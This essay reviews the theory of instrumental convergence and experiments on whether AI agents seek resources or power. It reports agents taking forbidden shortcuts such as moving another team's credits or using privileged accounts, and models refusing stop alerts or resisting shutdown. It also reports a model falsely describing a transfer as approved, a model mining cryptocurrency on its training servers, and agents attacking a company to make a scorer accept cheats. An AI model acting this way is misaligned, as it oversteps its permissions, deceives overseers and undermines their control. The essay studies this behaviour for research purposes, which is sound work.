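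The argument for convergence is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power. If it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, having that power would be at least nearly as good for it as any other position, whatever its goals. Tarsney thinks most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they were already in a good position or had to give up a lot to try. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up a quiet life, he thinks convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

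He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different pizzas and refused to give way.

Tarsney doesn't claim that developers will give real systems random goals, but he points out that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

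### Taking resources from places one does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when an agent would leave people alone. They imagine a universe divided into regions, where an agent can use resources from one region to change another. Some actions eventually return the resources they use, as solar panels return the energy it took to make them. The agent's goal is for the final state of the universe to score as highly as possible.

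Suppose people live in a region the agent doesn't care about, and the agent can score 100 in the other regions without their resources and 120 with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent gains more resources than it uses to collect them, every best plan involves taking them. This is true even if the agent cares a little about the people's region, so that the state of that region could change its score by at most 10, because it gains 20 elsewhere. If the state of that region could change its score by 30, we can no longer tell from their result what the agent would do.

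They illustrate this with a toy universe made of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit for a unit of energy and use that energy to turn a zero elsewhere into a one. Suppose it wants as many ones as possible in its own region, which reads 0000, and doesn't care about ours, which reads 1011. It burns all four of our digits and turns its own region into 1111. An agent that did care about ones in our region would still burn our zero or change it into a one, so we would be disappointed either way if we liked our region as it was.

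This helps to answer critics who think AI systems would leave us alone. Frank Tipler argued that the universe contains so many resources that powerful agents would not need ours. But a woman who owns a gold mine may still pick up a banknote from the pavement. An agent with plenty elsewhere would leave the earth's resources alone only if taking them used up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it hard to believe that it would, because every square meter of land receives energy from the sun and much of the land is covered with plants that store more.

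Other critics argue that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that agents would trade, but only while trading brought them more than taking things by force. Suppose an agent could gain 40 units of resources by trading with us. Seizing everything would bring it 100 units, but it would use up 80 overcoming our resistance, so it would gain only 20 and should trade. If it became strong enough to overcome us using only 10, it would gain 90 by force. People face the same temptation, but few are strong enough to defeat everyone else.

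Some people also doubt that anyone could predict what a superintelligent system would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare such a system to a very strong chess program, which we can predict will beat us even though we can't predict its moves.

The agent in their model always finds the best plan, which no real system could do, and they admit that the model deals only crudely with rivals of similar strength. The model also scores only the final state of the universe, so the agent can object to the lasting results of robbery but not to robbery itself. It therefore doesn't fit an agent like Thorstad, who would not rob the bank even if nobody ended up worse off in any way he could measure.

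### What the five explanations predict

The explanation that people acquire resources because they reason that resources will be useful gives the most direct prediction about artificial agents, because developers are trying to build systems that reason well. The other explanations apply to artificial agents only if something in their training or use has the effect that evolution, experience or society had on people.

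An inborn liking is harder to distinguish from an acquired end in an AI system than in a person, because training partly fills the roles of both evolution and experience. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to collect keys while its developers were training it to open chests, and then ignored the chests. We could call its interest in keys either inborn or acquired. The difference is clearer in systems that keep learning after their developers release them, since they could start to pursue for its own sake a resource that they first gathered only as a means.

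Institutions could lead to accumulation even if no system wanted it. Trading programs that reinvested their profits would in time control most of the money, just as companies that reinvest theirs come to hold most of the capital.

| Explanation of human acquisition | Prediction for artificial agents | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved motives in new surroundings | They do not seek wealth for status unless training gives them a similar motive. | Training rewards them for outdoing rivals or winning approval, and the motive carries over to new situations. |
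| An inborn liking for means | They gather a resource even when they have no use for it. | The resource raised their scores in most training tasks, especially while they planned too badly to see why it helped. |
| Reasoning about usefulness | They gather what helps with their goals and stop when more would cost more than it is worth. | They plan well, care about results far enough ahead, have a good chance of success, and have no stronger reason to hold back. |
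| Means that become ends | They go on gathering a resource after its original purpose has gone. | They keep learning while they use the resource, and nobody notices and corrects the change. |
| Institutions that reward accumulation | Systems that accumulate come to control more, whether or not they want to. | Owners compete, let their systems keep and reinvest what they earn, and copy the most profitable ones. |

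## What artificial agents have done so far

Artificial agents have seized objects in games, moved another team's money in simulated offices and, in one case, used their developers' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Similar acts may have different causes. An agent may take a resource because it helps with a task, because training gave it a liking for the resource, or because its instructions suggested taking it. As with people and money, observing what the agent does once the resource is no longer useful can help distinguish these causes.

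### Boxes, keys and shields

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in teams. The hiders gained a point when the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise. They got no reward for touching the boxes and ramps around them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

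The hiders seem to have taken the ramps only to keep them from the seekers, since a ramp locked far away was of no other use to them. But a hider that had come to like locking things for its own sake would have behaved the same way. To tell the difference, researchers could remove the seekers and see whether the hiders still locked the ramps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on the agent that collected keys. The agent moved through a maze and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra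 keys took time to collect and earned nothing. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner.

This closely resembles a means becoming an end, though a miser once knew what money was for, whereas the agent may never have treated keys as a means to anything. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because they appeared more often than opened chests and were correlated with reward in training. Its training could hardly have revealed the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar maze, points out that where keys are scarce, an agent that likes keys for their own sake behaves much like one that wants only chests.

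*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that kept collecting shields after they had become useless. Agents in the game earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them, and each shield could destroy one monster. This agent had trained only on 25-step games, in which there were almost always monsters nearby. In 200-step games, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this one kept collecting shields and so missed apples. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step games collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

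So training can give an agent a lasting preference for a means to its goal, and more varied training can prevent this. But these agents were small programs that each learned a single game, so they provide little evidence about systems that can work out in words what a resource is good for.

### Forbidden shortcuts at work

Most recent agents are language models connected to tools that let them run commands and edit files. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten such models from seven developers on seven simulated office tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service from running short of credits, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the shortcut was to submit a job through a privileged account the agent was not supposed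 to use. In other tasks, the shortcut was to interfere with maintenance or shutdown controls.

Every model did each job three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. That figure includes resisting shutdown and other shortcuts as well as taking resources. The table shows how many of the 86 runs came from each version. These counts were calculated from the total and the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

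| Version of the job | Rule about the shortcut | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forbidden | 4 |
| Someone is watching | Forbidden | 6 |
| Success is critical | Forbidden | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential wording | Forbidden | 3 |
| The rules are vague | Unclear | 14 |
| The shortcut is allowed and useful | Allowed | 17 |
| The shortcut is allowed but useless | Allowed | 1 |
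| The approved procedure doesn't work | Forbidden | 37 |

When the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 17 of 840 runs (about 2 per cent) if the approved procedure worked, and in about 18 per cent of runs if it didn't. When the approved procedure didn't work, most agents left the job unfinished rather than break the rules.

The experiment comes closest to testing whether agents still pursue credits or control that are no longer useful in the two versions that allowed the shortcut. The number of runs in which agents took the shortcut fell from 17 to 1 when it no longer helped. Agents that pursued credits or control for their own sake would have had no reason to stop, so this is good evidence that these agents pursued them mostly as a means.

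In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after trying the approved steps, and it moved exactly 500 from the other team. This also suggests that it took credits to cover the shortfall rather than for their own sake, since it might otherwise have taken more. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported that it was short and left the credits alone.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined what the agents did and wrote in the 86 runs. The scoring of three runs appears wrong or at least doubtful. In 74 of the other 83, the agent tried the approved procedure first, and in 78 it connected the shortcut with its task in its ordinary messages. But other language models did most of this classifying, and no human check has confirmed their classifications. An agent's own account may also be unreliable. One Gemini model described a transfer as approved by the finance department when it wasn't.

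Agents didn't break the rules more often when success was critical. The approved procedure still worked in those versions, so an agent could succeed without the shortcut however much was at stake. In the example of the employee who could steal $10 million, by contrast, a larger reward makes theft more tempting. The experiment would have been a better test if it had included a version with critical stakes and no working procedure.

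Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran these models again on the three jobs that had produced the most shortcuts, with the approved procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the policy, adding an explicit rule to the prompt, and letting them finish the job by formally reporting that they were stuck. We would expect the last result if the shortcut was a means of finishing. But the reminder didn't offer another way to finish, so its effect suggests that the rules also had some influence on the models once the rules were prominent.

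GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, but each had only 168 runs. A model that took shortcuts in 1 per cent of runs would still have about an 18 per cent chance of taking none in 168 runs, if the runs were independent. The runs also repeat the same seven jobs, so they are less varied than the same number of different jobs would be.

### Taking more than the job requires

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether agents acquire access or resources their work doesn't require, which is a different worry from whether they break rules to finish it. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them routine jobs, such as creating an account for an auditor. A model could do each job with modest access, but more access or resources offered some advantage. Another language model then judged whether the agent had gone beyond what the job needed.

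The judge flagged 1.8 per cent of 2,800 tasks as power-seeking. After people checked the 51 flagged cases and rejected 11, the estimates for individual models ranged from 0 to about 5.6 per cent. The average score for acquiring resources was about 0.9 per cent, compared with about 2.4 per cent for changing the system without permission.

Even these low figures probably include some behavior that isn't power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest rate, often finished one task and started the next without instructions because it could see a list of upcoming tasks. Azarm and colleagues think much of this was confusion.

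The scores are also rough. GPT-5 mini scored 3.7 per cent on resource acquisition but only 0.8 per cent on power-seeking overall, which should include resource acquisition. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the runs and was also one of the models tested. People didn't check every run it considered harmless, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

Threats had little effect on power-seeking. In some versions the agents learned that they would be terminated if they failed too many tasks, and the version with this threat alone had the lowest rate of power-seeking, 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by working harder. When its success rate fell just below the required 70 per cent, it went back to repair tasks it had failed, and said openly that it was doing so. It seems to have treated survival as a goal, at least for the moment, though a conscientious worker would also repair failed tasks.

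The same model refused 60 to 70 per cent of the security alerts that told it to abandon its work, and GPT-5.2 refused about 40 per cent. These refusals are a problem for anyone who needs to stop an agent quickly, but they are weak evidence of a motive to keep running. Although Azarm and colleagues call the alerts legitimate, they couldn't send Claude official system messages in the middle of a conversation, so the alerts arrived as messages from a user. Claude treated them as an attempt to impersonate the operators, much as an employee might suspect a trick if an email told her to stop work.

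### When the prompt or the training text suggests it

Azarm and colleagues also checked that their judge could recognize power-seeking by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges, expand its role and persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can detect obvious cases. But the model was following instructions, so these runs are not evidence of what it would do unprompted.

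Hopman and colleagues (2026), whose work Elstner summarizes, built four realistic settings in which agents could scheme to preserve themselves, protect their goals or acquire resources. Almost none did, though Gemini 3 Pro Preview schemed in 3 per cent of runs in one setting. When the researchers added text encouraging initiative and the pursuit of goals, the agents sometimes schemed at high rates. Similar text from the prompts of real products rarely had this effect.

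Some dramatic results may depend on how the instructions were worded. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, earlier studies found that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple mathematical tasks, but later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. An agent instructed both to finish the work and to allow a shutdown may carry on simply because it has decided that finishing comes first.

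An opposite error is possible if agents behave well because they recognize that they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that the agent recognized a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, though a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. The agent avoided the shortcut in 10 of those 11 runs.

Imitation is harder to rule out than a leading prompt as an explanation for an agent's behavior. Language models learn from human writing, in which people hoard money, embezzle it and ignore orders, and fictional machines resist being switched off. An agent might take another team's credits because that is how a story about a budget crisis would continue. AI systems could also copy the behavior of people who have a survival instinct, which weakens the argument that these systems have nothing like one because they never went through natural selection.

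Imitation could also produce the results in *Instrumental Choices*. People in stories usually have a reason to steal, so a model that imitated them well would also leave useless credits alone. Making a resource useless therefore can't show whether a system reasons about means or imitates people who do. The difference may not matter much for predicting what the system will do in familiar situations, but it could matter a great deal in situations that people have never written about.

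### Cryptocurrency on the training servers

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the temptation in advance. The developers of a model called ROME arranged no such temptation when they trained it on Alibaba's cloud servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper, reports that the model diverted some of the computing power meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency.

The first sign was a burst of security alerts about traffic from the training servers. The team suspected a faulty setting or an outside attack, but the alerts kept coming back. When the developers compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the model was running code. The model's logs showed that it had started these actions itself. Its tasks neither included nor required mining.

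That makes instructions an unlikely explanation. *Let It Flow* calls the behavior an instrumental side effect of training, but doesn't say what goal the mining served. Coins could be useful to an agent with plans beyond its current task, but nothing in the developers' account suggests that ROME had such plans or tried to spend any coins. A learned liking is also possible, though the account doesn't show that mining ever raised the model's scores.

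ROME may instead have been copying people, some of whom hijack servers to mine cryptocurrency. It learned from about a million collections of code and from records of command-line work on developer forums. The developers do not report how often the mining happened or quote the logs. The case is good evidence that a model can divert a valuable resource without being asked, but why ROME did so is unknown.

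Training by trial and error can produce behavior that nobody requested. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to. However, the loopholes led to higher rewards, which readily explains why the models used them.

The motive is clearer in a more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written for the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents were trying to get a test's scorer to accept cheats. This suggests that they wanted access as a means to that end.

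### How to tell reasoning from a learned liking

If the system trained to run simulated companies were paid in credits and gathered them whenever it could, researchers could find out why by changing its environment in several ways.

| Change | An agent that reasons about usefulness | An agent with a learned liking for credits |
|---|---|---|
| Credits stop helping, and the agent knows it | Stops gathering them | Goes on gathering them |
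| An easier way to finish the task appears | Switches to it | Goes on gathering credits as well |
| A new kind of resource would help, but credits wouldn't | Gathers the new resource | Still prefers credits |

The agent that collected shields shows why the results may be mixed. Once the monsters were gone, it collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have, but more than it needed. A system could similarly understand what credits are for and still have some liking for them. Researchers could measure that liking by attaching a drawback to useless credits, such as a delay in finishing the task, and finding out how large a drawback the agent would accept.

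The researchers should invent the new resource in the last row, because a model's training data describes people seeking money and computing power but wouldn't describe anyone seeking a resource that was just made up. If the agent worked out from a description that the invented resource would help, and gathered it, simple imitation would be a less likely explanation.

Each test depends on what the agent believes. An agent that hasn't noticed that credits are useless may go on gathering them by mistake, like the dogs that kept jumping after the shocks had stopped. Researchers should therefore check that the agent can correctly say what credits will do before they watch what it does with them. Even then, an agent that expects further tasks could sensibly keep useless credits in case they become useful later, as the woman with ten possible projects did. The researchers would have to convince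 the agent that nothing carries over to later tasks.

Neither of the larger 2026 experiments ran long enough to show whether a liking develops with use. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps per task and ten tasks in a row, and they recommend studies that last days or weeks. The founder had twenty years to become attached to making money. An agent that keeps learning while it manages a budget for a year would be a better comparison, particularly if researchers tested it at the start and end.
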